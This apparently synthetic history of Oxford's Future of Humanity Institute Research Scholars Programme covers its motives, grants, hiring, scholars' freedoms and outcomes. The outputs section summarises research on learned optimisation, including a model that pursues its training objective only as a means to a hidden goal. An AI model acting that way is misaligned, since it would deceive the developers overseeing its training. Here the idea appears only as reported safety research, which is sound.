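# The Founding and Design of the Future of Humanity Institute's Research Scholars Programme

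## Why the institute started the programme, and who paid for it

The Research Scholars Programme (RSP) was a two-year salaried programme for early-career researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a multidisciplinary research institute at the University of Oxford. FHI launched it in October 2018 with Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician by training, as director. Scholars were university employees but had far more say than most junior researchers over what they worked on.

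The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, and it lasted until April 2024. Its staff studied large questions about humanity's future that few academics worked on. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024) is a history by Anders Sandberg, who worked there from its early years and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. According to Sandberg, the staff looked for neglected topics that deserved attention, tried to show that progress on them was possible, and hoped to hand them over once a field had formed. FHI grew from three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its first years to around 40 staff just before the pandemic.

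The institute was administratively part of the Faculty of Philosophy, in Oxford's Humanities Division. The scholars' posts were in the faculty too, as the institute's *Senior Research Scholar* job description shows. This was an awkward fit for people who worked on pandemics or machine learning. Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments from any discipline other than philosophy.

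In the third quarter of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) listed four focus areas in its regular update, including AI safety, AI strategy and biorisk. AI safety is technical research on making AI systems behave as intended and avoid causing harm. FHI's team had just published a paper on letting a human step in while a learning system explores. AI strategy, which FHI later called AI governance, covers the institutions, policies and norms that shape how AI is built and used. An intern was then using game theory to model races between AI developers. Biorisk, or biosecurity, is work on preventing and preparing for natural, accidental or deliberate biological catastrophes. FHI researchers had published three papers on it that quarter.

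The remaining area, macrostrategy, is the study of which present actions most affect the long-term future, and of how to reason about that question. Much of it is a search for what Bostrom called crucial considerations, which are facts or arguments that would radically change the value of a course of action. Sandberg compares finding one to realising that you have been holding a map upside down. The standard example of a macrostrategic concern is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically losing humanity's long-term potential. Anyone who accepts that such risks are substantial may have to reorder many other priorities. No university department teaches macrostrategy as a subject, so new researchers don't have degrees in it.

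The same 2017 update's entry on Cotton-Barratt mentions work on "plans for researcher training at FHI", which dates the planning of the programme. It doesn't give a reason for the plans. On 27 April 2018, in *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance*, an episode of the careers podcast 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris (2018) told listeners that Cotton-Barratt was hiring for a selective two-year programme.

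### Two accounts of the motive

Sandberg traces the programme to FHI's experience with job applicants. Vacancies attracted great interest, but the staff often felt that candidates were too focused on narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research to other people's. This mattered a great deal at FHI, where a philosopher might end up working with a reinsurance company on catastrophe models and where, according to Sandberg, colleagues prized interest in other disciplines. FHI therefore decided to bring in promising young researchers for two years so that they could learn from the institute's wide-ranging discussions and contribute to them.

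Cotton-Barratt gave a different account in March 2021, in Times Higher Education's *Oxford career oasis gives scholars time to escape tunnel vision*. In this account, the programme began with the realisation that very few people already at FHI had reached their current topics by a straight academic path. Cotton-Barratt, for example, had written a doctoral thesis in geometric group theory before turning to questions about moral uncertainty. Cotton-Barratt asked whether there shouldn't be better ways of arriving at these topics if they were so important. Academic careers tended to funnel people into established fields, and important questions that nobody was yet tackling suffered from "a bit of a chicken and egg problem".

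A researcher at the start of a career needs grants, a supervisor and the respect of peers. An established field supplies these because people already work in it. A researcher who thinks a neglected question matters more may find no grant scheme for it and no supervisor who knows it. In Cotton-Barratt's view, peers are also slower to give credit to someone who takes on such a problem independently. The established field is therefore the prudent choice, but each researcher who chooses it leaves the neglected question with as few people as before, so the next one to consider it faces the same deterrent.

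A salary from FHI interrupts this circle for two years. It replaces the grant, and FHI's researchers can partly fill in for the missing supervisor and peers. The scholar then returns to a job market that may still have no posts for people working on the question, unless enough other researchers have taken it up in the meantime or an employer such as FHI has an opening.

The two accounts are compatible, since careers that funnel people into established fields will produce the sort of applicant Sandberg describes, but they differ on whose problem the programme addressed. Sandberg describes a shortage in FHI's own recruitment. If that was the problem, the natural test is whether the institute and its neighbours could afterwards hire people with more breadth. Cotton-Barratt describes a fault in academic careers generally, and told Times Higher Education that many more universities and departments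 could benefit from a similar scheme. On this view, a scholar who left Oxford for good to work on an important question elsewhere would count as a success.

Cotton-Barratt's account dates from more than two years after the launch and Sandberg's from more than five, so what people said in 2018 deserves extra weight. Cotton-Barratt had already made much of the later argument in the April 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, saying that people often start a PhD because that is the usual way to become a researcher, then discover that they do not want to work on the topic. Cotton-Barratt also thought that people were still confused about many of the world's most important problems, and that research on them needed people with a good sense of which answers were missing. Cotton-Barratt therefore saw value in itself in working out how to build intellectual communities around such problems. These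 remarks were not offered as the official rationale for the programme, but they show that the 2021 account was not invented in hindsight.

The closest thing to a statement of the programme's aims is a short recruiting text by Cotton-Barratt, which circulated before the application deadline of 11 July 2018. Cotton-Barratt promised that the programme would employ a few curious thinkers and give them mentorship to improve their judgement about which questions to pursue "from the perspective of securing a flourishing future". The sample questions ranged from the lessons of the industrial revolution to the implications of intelligent aliens. The Future of Humanity Institute repeated the sentence about judgement almost word for word in a 2019 job notice, so the people running the programme were evidently satisfied with it. The institute's 2018 announcement of the programme's funding was vaguer,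 describing opportunities for early-career researchers that would encourage critical thinking about advanced technologies and other challenges.

These texts contain no complaint about narrow applicants, though an institute would be unlikely to put one in an advertisement. The breadth of the sample questions fits Sandberg's story, but the emphasis on judgement fits Cotton-Barratt's better, because it treats choosing a topic as a skill that people can learn and that ordinary research training neglects.

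In *AMA Owen Cotton-Barratt RSP director*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2020, Cotton-Barratt admitted to starting with only an implicit theory of change, meaning an unwritten idea of how the programme would do good. An important part of it was the sense that there was significant value somewhere in this area, so the approach was "let's try it" and narrow it down later. Cotton-Barratt had also found that mentoring junior researchers was a good use of time, and believed that a lack of mentoring was holding the research community back.

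By then Cotton-Barratt also described the shortage more broadly than either account of the motive does. He said there were too few people who are decent at working out what to do among innumerable possibilities, and that research was only one of the places where they were useful. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* page of 2020–21 also describes a skill of choosing actions for their overall effects. Neither statement is evidence of what FHI intended in 2018, when the stated aim was judgement about what to work on.

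### Importance and curiosity

Governments already press universities to show the practical impact of their work, and many academics feel that purely curiosity-driven research is losing ground. Times Higher Education suggested to Cotton-Barratt that FHI's agenda, which asks researchers to begin from what matters, might sound like more of the same, though sometimes on a galactic timescale.

Cotton-Barratt conceded that academics often do their best work out of curiosity, not for impact, but replied that universities need more places where they can follow that curiosity into big, important topics without so much pressure. In the April 2018 interview, Cotton-Barratt called a sense of what is interesting and what is boring a powerful intellectual tool, because good researchers often avoid a dead end out of boredom well before they could say what is wrong with it. But the space of possible questions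 is enormous, and nobody has looked at more than a little of it. A researcher could therefore choose an area for its importance, spend time in it, and then pick the particular question they find most fascinating.

The argument depends on how easily people can become fascinated by a subject once they have looked at it for long enough. If that is difficult, choosing an area by its importance would push some scholars towards work they do less well. Cotton-Barratt drew largely on his own experience as a mathematician who still loved mathematics and found it easy to get interested in other subjects. Carina Prunkl, a scholar in the first cohort, also changed subjects, moving from the philosophy of physics to the ethics of AI. She told Times Higher Education that the programme had given her the freedom to think about what she was actually interested in. Both had reason to think well of the programme,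 and people who cannot redirect their curiosity were presumably less likely to apply.

Asked in 2020 how the programme might turn out to have had no impact, Cotton-Barratt suggested that scholars might on average have achieved more without it, perhaps because normal academic pressures are "surprisingly helpful motivationally". Cotton-Barratt acknowledged in the Times Higher Education interview that two years was a "relatively extreme version" of the idea of freeing researchers from those pressures; an engineering department might gain a lot from a one-week version.

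### The grants

In its early years, FHI had too little money it could spend freely, so researchers sometimes had to take on less relevant subjects to bring in funding. They also felt obliged to write papers that other academics would recognise as normal work. According to Sandberg's report, FHI's main backers before 2017 gave about £4.4 million in all. Roughly 60 per cent came from what is now the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary research school within the university, and the rest came from the reinsurer Amlin and private donors. FHI also received some project grants.

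That changed with Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017. In July 2018 it recommended up to £13,428,434 over three years for work on AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute* grant page. An "education and training program" under Cotton-Barratt was among the largest pieces, along with biosecurity research and FHI's AI governance team. The page doesn't list a separate sum for any of them, so the programme's share is unknown.

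The Future of Humanity Institute announced the gift as up to £13.3 million, with £6 million committed up front and the rest dependent on hiring. It was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), dated 10 October, names a second donor, the philanthropic organisation Good Ventures, which had operated Open Philanthropy until the previous year. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy and had co-written an FHI report in 2014, hoped it would help talented new people enter the field. FHI said the money would help it launch the programme, but Cotton-Barratt was already recruiting in April, before the award.

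The hiring condition tied the later payments to FHI's ability to fill posts. This protected the donor from paying for an expansion that might not happen, but left FHI dependent on the speed of the university's administration. By the last update to its grant page, in January 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810. That is about £9.4 million, or 70 per cent of the ceiling, at $1.30 to the pound, roughly the average rate of those years. According to Sandberg, a large part of the grant remained unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to process appointments and later imposed hiring freezes.

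The 2018 grant covered the programme's costs until 2021. Each scholar stayed for two years, so this was enough for the cohorts that began in October 2018 and September 2019, but later hires would need other funding. In May 2020 Open Philanthropy therefore recommended two grants, totalling £1,298,023 ($1,586,224), to hire future scholars. A single officer had investigated the 2018 grant, whereas a committee set the 2020 amount by pooling its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy said only that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups.

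FHI used part of the 2018 gift for a companion scheme for doctoral students. According to the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* page, up to eight scholarships were available to people starting a DPhil (Oxford's PhD) in 2019–20. Their research had to address questions crucial to humanity's long-term prospects, but they could work in fields as different as computer science, international relations and philosophy. Applicants first had to win a place in an ordinary Oxford department. FHI then invited recommended candidates to apply for the scholarship, which included full funding, a desk at the institute and the option to take part in the Research Scholars Programme.

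Sandberg presents the two schemes together as responses to the need for more talent in FHI's interdisciplinary areas, but they suited people at different stages. A doctoral student already had a department and at least the outline of a topic, and the scholarship added money and the company of people in other fields. RSP was for those who had not yet settled on a question. Cotton-Barratt's remarks in the April 2018 interview are consistent with offering both. He described a PhD as a long commitment that many people enter by default, but said that a talented student with an idea for a valuable topic could quite likely find a supervisor glad to take it on.

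The doctoral scholars came from nearly every academic division of the university and included students of law, clinical medicine and zoology. The first arrived in September 2019, and the Future of Humanity Institute made RSP responsible for them. Together with the second cohort of research scholars, they more than doubled the number of junior researchers RSP looked after. Open Philanthropy added $939,263 for new DPhil positions in February 2020. In 2021 it recommended its last and largest follow-up grant, $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's "early career researcher programs", which may have included programmes other than RSP.

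## How the posts were advertised and filled

The known adverts from 2018 went to people who already followed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or who shared its interest in risks from AI. On 16 June the EA Newsletter, which had 48,077 subscribers, carried a one-line notice that FHI was accepting applications. The same edition told readers to expect a big hiring push at FHI in June and July. On 29 June, twelve days before the deadline, a user called habryka recommended the programme on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI.

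FHI was still looking for applicants at that point. The post included Cotton-Barratt's short recruiting text. habryka had asked him what he usually sent people, so others had probably received it privately too. The text opens with the sample questions, which include, besides those about the industrial revolution and intelligent aliens, whether AI or biotechnology is more likely to transform the world in the next two decades, whether the development of nuclear weapons holds any lessons, and whether what humanity might achieve over millions of years should affect decisions today. It then mentions the job and the mentorship, which Cotton-Barratt offered to people who found such questions compelling.

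Interest was the main qualification in this text. It doesn't mention degrees, publications or academic subjects, and no single subject would equip anyone to answer all of the questions. A historian of the nuclear age and a molecular biologist could each find a question related to their work. Specialists who wanted another post in the same field would probably have stopped reading, which suited the institute because, by Sandberg's account, it saw too many narrow applicants. But the text was also likely to put off people who saw no point in thinking millions of years ahead. It therefore selected for interest in the distant future as well as for curiosity, and readers of LessWrong were unusually likely to have both.

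Habryka's own recommendation was narrower, stressing existential risk, rationality and AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Habryka particularly urged three groups to apply: recent graduates who had considered academia but found no way to work there on what they cared about; people whose careers would probably never let them make progress on the problems they thought most important; and anyone who had long wanted to pursue a research project but worried about money or had no productive place to work.

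All of these readers already had some idea of what mattered but lacked a position from which to work on it. Cotton-Barratt's text promised help with deciding what to work on, which suited the person with a long-cherished project least. By 2020–21, the Future of Humanity Institute was telling people with a clear long-term plan that they might do better to start on it immediately alongside experts, for instance in a PhD, though it may not have given that advice in 2018.

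The post drew two comments. One commenter thought the programme especially good for people who wanted to stay in academia but would otherwise end up working on the favourite topics of whichever PhD supervisors were available. They had repeatedly seen competent people hold back because they weren't sure they would fit, and advised such people to apply anyway, since applying takes little effort and is usually informative. The other commenter saw a reason to hold back, having had little luck getting replies from organisations that worked on existential risk. They expected to hear nothing, learn nothing and waste the time they spent applying.

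The EA Newsletter of 7 August 2018 reported that FHI had received an "overwhelming number of excellent applicants" and would announce its hires soon. FHI was still recruiting a project manager to help run the programme. By early 2019, the university's recruitment system automatically emailed applicants about their progress, although an automatic rejection gives an applicant little to learn from.

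### The job and who could apply

The fullest description of the job comes from the second round, in early 2019, when the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) advertised for Senior Research Scholars. The post was full-time, at 37.5 hours a week, and lasted 24 months, with a possible extension if there was funding. It was on Grade 7 of the university's pay scale, at £32,236 to £36,609 a year. None of the known notices gives the salary for the first round or the grade of the junior post. By 2020–21, FHI said only that it paid scholars according to experience.

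Open Philanthropy's grants paid for the posts, but the scholars were university staff on fixed-term contracts. This helped people from abroad, because the university offered visa support and loans to cover visa costs for staff and their dependants. FHI didn't extend this to everyone who worked on the programme. When it advertised for a project coordinator in mid-2019, candidates already needed the right to work in the UK.

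According to the Future of Humanity Institute's 2020–21 programme page, scholars legally had to live in the UK while employed, and in normal times FHI expected them in the office an average of three days a week. Part-time work was sometimes possible, but fully remote work was not.

By early 2019 the programme had two job titles, Research Scholar and Senior Research Scholar. According to the 2020–21 page, the jobs were much alike in practice but differed in the experience they required. Research Scholar was for applicants without significant research experience, typically people who had finished a first degree or were about to, though people with a master's degree and doctoral students could also apply. Senior Research Scholar was for those who had done significant research, whether they held a PhD or a master's degree plus further experience. Anyone in doubt could apply for both.

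For the senior post in 2019, FHI required a master's degree in a "relevant technical field", a term it used broadly to include political science and analytic philosophy. Applicants also needed some experience of contributing to publications or presentations, an interest in research that makes a difference, and an open mind about how to do it. A PhD, a strong publication record and deep familiarity with FHI's concerns were desirable but not essential.

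By 2020–21 FHI described its technical degree requirement as soft, and said that historians and social scientists might fit well. It did not require a first-class degree, though it warned that applicants without one might have a slightly lower chance of selection. The scholars who left in autumn 2020 were at quite different career stages. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* (2020) lists Xavier Tierney, who was about to start a master's degree in economics, and Carina Prunkl, who was moving to a postdoctoral fellowship.

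### The selection steps

Applicants in early 2019 sent the Future of Humanity Institute a CV, a covering letter that addressed the selection criteria, the names of two referees and a research proposal. The proposal had to present three project ideas in no more than 1,200 words and explain why each would be valuable, how exactly the applicant would carry it out, and what the applicant's biggest concerns about it were. FHI preferred ideas that differed from one another and didn't mind if they were unpolished. Successful applicants didn't have to pursue any of the ideas they had proposed.

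Applicants had to propose three research ideas, where an ordinary proposal defends only one. The limit of about 400 words for each left no room for a long literature review that could obscure a weak idea. The preference for different ideas rewarded breadth. Applicants were also asked for concerns about their own ideas, and identifying the flaw most likely to make a project worthless takes more judgement than admitting that it might take longer than planned.

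FHI planned to notify longlisted applicants on Friday 22 February. They then had a short time to complete a two-to-four-hour analysis task. This gave the committee a sample of each person's own work, done under roughly the same conditions, whereas a CV mostly shows what opportunities someone has had and a proposal may have benefited from weeks of advice from friends. The task should have helped applicants with few publications. But people with demanding jobs or small children find a quick deadline harder to meet, and a few hours' analysis can't show whether someone will persist with a difficult question for months.

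References could partly fill that gap. FHI took them up for everyone on the longlist and used them to decide whom to interview. Interviews followed in March. The job description doesn't describe their content, but they were presumably the best opportunity to judge how applicants explained their ideas and responded to objections. The new scholars were due to start on 23 September, which left them about six months to give notice and obtain visas. The first cohort had less than three months between the application deadline and the start of the programme.

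In the 2020 round, the Future of Humanity Institute kept the same order of steps but changed the proposal into a research statement of 1,000 to 1,500 words. Applicants described two projects instead of three, in about 350 words each, and answered the same questions about value, method and concerns. They also listed other project ideas, which didn't have to be research, and concrete questions they were curious about. FHI wanted questions with definite answers that the applicant could imagine finding over months or years. Listing questions tested curiosity more directly than the earlier format, since people can write a good project proposal on a subject that doesn't interest them. FHI advised applicants to stick to questions that felt real to them, perhaps because people may fake curiosity when asked to show it.

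### Cohorts and acceptance rates

In its 2020 advert for about eight salaried posts, FHI announced that it was hiring a "second cohort", likely to start in spring 2021. This was in fact the third cohort, as the programme's project manager, Rose Hadshar (2020), described it that August in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*. FHI had written in mid-2019 that the first cohort contained nine scholars and that the second would arrive that September, and Times Higher Education reported in March 2021 that the third would start the following month. The likeliest explanation for "second" is that someone reused the wording of the previous round's advert and forgot to change the number.

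FHI announced that ten scholars would leave in autumn 2020, although only nine had started in 2018. At least one of those leaving had probably joined in 2019 and left early, since Hadshar's count of 19 scholars in all matches a first cohort of nine and a second of ten.

According to Hadshar, the first round attracted about 150 applications for the nine places (6 per cent) and the second about 250 for the ten (4 per cent). FHI's summer research fellowship, a much shorter commitment, took 27 people from about 300 applicants, or 9 per cent. Max Daniel, a scholar in the first cohort, added that a summer fellowship the year before had taken 11 from about 90, or 12 per cent.

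These figures count only the people who started. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that a few others had declined offers, so the chance of receiving an offer was a little higher. If three people had declined across the two rounds, for instance, FHI would have made 22 offers to about 400 applicants, and the combined rate would rise from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent.

### How many were insiders?

A forum user asked in August 2020 what share of scholars had come from "cold applications". Cotton-Barratt replied under Hadshar's post that just under half of the successful applicants had been strangers to everyone on the selection committee. About half of the rest had spoken to him once, and usually to nobody else on the committee. For the 19 scholars, that would be about nine strangers, five people who had had one conversation and five with more contact. Cotton-Barratt was answering from memory and said he hadn't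 checked carefully.

That is a fairly open result for a small institute in a small field, but it doesn't show that strangers and acquaintances had equal chances, because Cotton-Barratt didn't say how many of the unsuccessful applicants had also spoken to the committee. If one in ten of all applicants had done so, about 40 acquaintances would have competed for the two cohorts and ten would have got in, a success rate of 25 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the 360 strangers. Even a gap like that wouldn't prove favouritism, since people who sought out Cotton-Barratt to discuss these questions may have been better suited to the job, and he may have encouraged the most promising of them to apply.

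Daniel recalled that he knew none of the other eight members of the first cohort even moderately well, although he had worked for an effective altruism organisation in Berlin since 2016 and had been to several of the movement's conferences. He had briefly met two of them at events and heard of two more, and the other four were completely new to him. This pleasantly surprised him, because he considered the movement too insular. He was about to become the programme's project manager, which gave him some reason to present it well, but his details are specific and he volunteered his own earlier contacts with the committee. He had spoken to Cotton-Barratt three to five times before his interview, and had once applied to an organisation run by another member.

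Daniel's account makes it unlikely that the first cohort was a single group of friends. It doesn't rule out close ties between some of the others and people in Oxford, since Daniel thought he was less well connected than staff at effective altruism's main English-speaking organisations. Scholars who were unknown to him or to the committee may also have been involved in effective altruism already, because the known adverts had circulated among the movement's followers.

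Familiarity with effective altruism could help an applicant even if the committee ignored personal connections. When someone asked about avoidable mistakes, Hadshar named two that had led to rejections. Some applicants described the value of their ideas too narrowly and didn't discuss the long term, while others seemed overconfident and neglected possible obstacles. The questioner had previously applied to an effective altruism organisation and learned that it wanted more detail about obstacles, which they had not expected after writing research proposals elsewhere.

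FHI explicitly asked for concerns in 2019, so any careful applicant could avoid the second mistake. The first was easier for an outsider to make. FHI mentioned its interest in humanity's long-term prospects in a general passage about the institute in the job description, but in the proposal instructions it asked only why each project would be valuable. A newcomer might reasonably have answered that it would fill a gap in the literature. By 2020–21 FHI listed attention to scope and long-term impact among its selection criteria, so newcomers had a better chance of knowing what sort of value the committee meant.

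## What scholars were free to work on

Once in post, scholars did not have to pursue the project ideas in their applications. In early 2019, the Future of Humanity Institute let senior scholars decide which activities mattered most for their own development, within guidelines from the director and the project manager. By 2020–21, according to the institute's programme page, scholars largely set their own priorities and had no obligation to specialise. Some studied one set of related questions in depth, while others tried several fields and methods.

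By then FHI wanted the work to be "macrostrategy-driven", meaning that scholars should choose it by thinking first about its long-term consequences. The work did not have to be macrostrategy, or even research. A scholar could write software or advise a ministry if they chose to do so for its long-term consequences. Writing about the far future only to get a paper published would not have qualified.

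This condition restricted why scholars chose a project more than what they studied, so it was hard to enforce. A clever person can find a long-term justification for almost any project they already like. FHI presumably relied on selecting scholars who cared about the long term.

The programme gave salaried researchers so much time to choose their projects partly because, in many domains, the most important action may be many times as valuable as the second most important. Sandberg counts this idea among FHI's guiding concepts. Suppose that two years on a typical project produce 5 units of value and two years on the best one produce 100. A scholar who spends six months finding the best project, and completes three-quarters of it in the time left, produces 75. The search is worthwhile only if people can recognise the best project when they see it and the gap is that large. In 2020 one of the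 scholars was investigating whether such claims about opportunities for doing good were true.

### Four uses of time

FHI's 2020–21 page divided scholars' activities into research, learning, applied work and "meta", its term for planning and reflection. It set no fixed share for any of them.

Research was the only activity that FHI expected of every scholar, at least some of the time. It included writing papers and technical reports, working through a confusion, and writing a good summary of an area that lacked one. Scholars did much of their learning on the job, and also worked through textbooks and took courses. FHI hoped they would leave with views on what the future might look like in tens, thousands or billions of years, and on which technologies were most likely to transform the world within decades.

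Applied work covered advising, teaching, organising events and managing projects. For instance, scholars mentored participants in FHI's summer fellowship, who each had six weeks to produce a research article or something similar, according to FHI's *Summer Research Fellowship* page. Planning and reflection ranged from getting unstuck on an immediate problem to thinking about a career. FHI encouraged scholars to spend working hours on this because it considered planning an important part of improving judgement.

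Scholars used this freedom very differently. In answers that Hadshar published in August 2020, one scholar described mostly solitary research and writing in Oxford's libraries and the FHI office. Another travelled to the United States every few weeks in some quarters, and in others mainly walked in Christ Church Meadow, thought, and drew on whiteboards. According to a reply under the post, most scholars were in the academic camp, a few were working on policy "and having a fair bit of success", and plenty fitted neither description.

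### The job description of early 2019

The 2019 advert for senior scholars reads more like one for an ordinary research post. FHI asked them to develop questions and methods "within the specific context of existential risk and artificial intelligence strategy", to publish in venues such as peer-reviewed journals, and to present papers at conferences. It also asked them to come up with ideas for raising research income, if necessary. The description doesn't include the phrase "macrostrategy-driven" or the four uses of time.

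FHI described the job more broadly in public by 2020–21, but this does not show that scholars had gained freedom in the meantime. The earlier job description covered one post at one university grade, and employers tend to write such documents to satisfy a personnel department. The later page addressed curious readers at both levels of experience. Even the job description allowed for learning and "direct organizing", and scholars helped to run several summer programmes in 2019, including the European Summer Program in Rationality. Cotton-Barratt's 2018 recruiting text had already included topics well beyond AI strategy. The formal duties of 2019 were probably narrower than what scholars did in practice, though a senior scholar who read them literally would have had good reason to worry about publications.

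### What they produced

FHI's list of highlights shows the range of scholars' work, but not what a typical scholar achieved. FHI deliberately left the list incomplete, chose items partly to illustrate different kinds of success, and warned that the list favoured publicly visible work.

The best-known example from AI safety is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, June 2019), which examines what happens when training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Training favours systems that score well on an objective specified by the programmers, but a system may acquire a different goal that produces the same behaviour during training. In the paper's toy example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and the two goals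 lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

They named the problem of matching a system's learned goal to the training objective "inner alignment". "Outer alignment" is the separate problem of matching the training objective to what the programmers intended. They also described a more worrying case, in which a system understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other end. Researchers were still citing the paper in 2025, for example in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Of its five authors, only Chris van Merwijk is among the scholars FHI named as leaving in 2020. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, supported the research.

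In AI governance, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a way to find early warning signs of transformative progress in AI. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event, then map which milestones depend on which others. Those that underpin many others become the "canaries" to watch, named after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. The paper sketched how this might work for harms from language models and for machines that could outdo people at every task. Cremer and Whittlestone called the method a prototype and hoped that early warnings would give the public time to influence the technology. Carla Zoe Cremer had posts at both FHI and a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. Jess Whittlestone belonged only to the Cambridge centre, so Cremer must be the scholar whose work FHI was claiming. Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) republished the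 paper as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

The biosecurity example joins two of FHI's fields. In *Assessing the risks posed by the convergence of artificial intelligence and biotechnology*, O'Brien and Nelson (2020) expected the combination to improve disease surveillance and the discovery of medical countermeasures, but warned that it could also bring new risks. Cassidy Nelson was a scholar in the group that left that autumn. She continued to work on the subject, and later, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, she and Rose wrote *Report launch*, which introduced a report on how AI might make it easier to develop biological weapons.

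In the 2020 macrostrategy article *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg reasoned that a catastrophe must get past three layers of defence to kill everyone. People may prevent it, respond before it becomes global, or survive it in sufficient numbers to recover. The probability of extinction is therefore the product of three probabilities of failure, and halving any one of them halves the total. Their advice is usually to invest substantially in all three layers, rather than only in prevention.

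Max Daniel was the only scholar among the three authors. The article's web references have access dates from August 2018, two months before the first cohort started, so at least some of the work predates the programme. Scholars could evidently work on projects with senior colleagues as well as invent their own.

The highlights included software and policy advice as well as research. Foretold.io was a free, open-source forecasting website where people could enter full probability distributions. Someone predicting next month's infections could assign probabilities across the full range of possible totals, while a simpler site might only let them estimate the chance of the total exceeding 10,000. Scholars also advised the Czech and British governments on COVID-19 and the Mexican government on its AI strategy. The scholar Fin Moorhouse worked on creative and writing projects and assisted the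 philosopher Toby Ord, according to his profile in CJLPA's *Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti*.

### From black holes to AI ethics

Carina Prunkl changed subject about as much as the programme allowed. She had two degrees in physics, a master's in the philosophy of physics and an Oxford doctorate in philosophy, according to Utrecht University's page *Dr. Carina Prunkl*. When she became a scholar, her expertise was in questions such as whether the entropy physicists ascribe to black holes is the same quantity that appears in the theory of heat engines. In *Black Hole Entropy is Thermodynamic Entropy* (March 2019), she and Christopher Timpson argued that it is.

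So she was still publishing physics-related work five months into the post. The Future of Humanity Institute included the article in its list of publications, a few lines from papers on engineered pathogens. It also listed Harvard's Black Hole Initiative among the places scholars had visited, without naming the visitor.

Within about a year, Prunkl was speaking and writing on the new subject. She and Allan Dafoe, who led FHI's work on AI governance, were scheduled to speak on AI governance and ethics at an Oxford seminar in December 2019, and gave the talk on 27 January 2020, according to the University of Oxford's *Carina Prunkl* podcast page. That year she wrote with Whittlestone on research priorities in AI ethics. She also helped write a guide for researchers who had to describe the wider effects of their work when submitting papers to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In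 October 2020 she moved to a postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI.

Prunkl told Times Higher Education that it is hard to change research focus, especially after a PhD, and that AI ethics seemed a way to apply her skills for the good of the world, "rather than sitting in my armchair and thinking about black holes". Postdoctoral employers normally want evidence of work in the field, which someone leaving the philosophy of physics doesn't have. Two salaried years gave her time to produce some, with colleagues who already knew the area. She stayed in the field and later became an assistant professor in the ethics of technology at Utrecht. By 2026 she was at the French research institute Inria and was one of two lead writers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

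She names the obstacle the programme removed, so it plausibly mattered. But universities were hiring in AI ethics by 2020, and a determined philosopher with a physics background might have entered the field without it.

### Where the first leavers went

Ten scholars left the programme in autumn 2020, and eight let the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) publish their plans. Three of the eight stayed on FHI's staff. Van Merwijk joined the AI safety team, Daniel became the programme's project manager, and Nelson continued as acting co-lead of the biotechnology team while finishing her doctorate. Ondrej Bajgar had an offer of a funded Oxford doctorate in autonomous machines and an affiliation with FHI.

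Prunkl also stayed in Oxford. The other three left. Ashwin Acharya took a job as a research analyst at a centre that studies emerging technology and planned to study security part-time at Georgetown University. Ozzie Gooen had a $200,000 grant to run the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, and Xavier Tierney was going to the London School of Economics for a master's degree.

These are good outcomes for people early in their careers, but they can't show what the programme caused. FHI had picked the first cohort largely for their promise, and promising people tend to find good positions anyway. A useful comparison would follow applicants who declined an offer or narrowly missed one. FHI published no such comparison, and only a few people had declined. The three jobs at FHI are also weak evidence because FHI both ran the programme and did the hiring. They do fit Sandberg's account that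 FHI's motive was to find broader recruits for itself.

### What scholars valued, and whom FHI warned

Hadshar's collection is the best source for how scholars experienced this freedom. She gave them a series of prompts and published anonymous answers from about 11 of the 19. She was recruiting at the time. She dropped prompts that drew few answers or that she thought unhelpful, lightly edited some of the rest for clarity, and told readers that the sample probably wasn't representative. The other scholars may have been busy or less positive about the programme.

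Within those limits, respondents praised their freedom most consistently. When asked what they liked best, one answered "Definitely the near-total freedom", and another named having the time to decide what to do and then do it. A third respondent was personally committed to every project they spent time on. A scholar who had used the programme to establish themselves in a new field called it the best career decision available at the time. Some benefits had little to do with research. One respondent had joined partly to work on their health, and another thought, "somewhat ironically", that the programme had done more for their personal growth than for their career or their impact on the world. Several of these respondents also found the lack of structure difficult.

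By 2020–21 FHI openly warned that people might be better off elsewhere if they had a settled topic, or an opportunity that would teach them more or do more good directly. People planning careers in policy or grant-making could fit in well if they had some interest in doing research. The advice about settled topics was not a strict rule in practice, as one of Hadshar's respondents had arrived with a fairly specific vision and wanted a good place to study independently. FHI also warned people who preferred detailed management and guidance, because it thought the programme worked best for those who were excited to choose their own path.

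## How scholars were mentored and managed

According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)'s early 2019 job description, scholars reported to the programme's director, Cotton-Barratt, and to its project manager. Hadshar was project manager by mid-2019, and Daniel moved into that role in autumn 2020. Bostrom was above them as head of FHI, and the Faculty of Philosophy was the employer.

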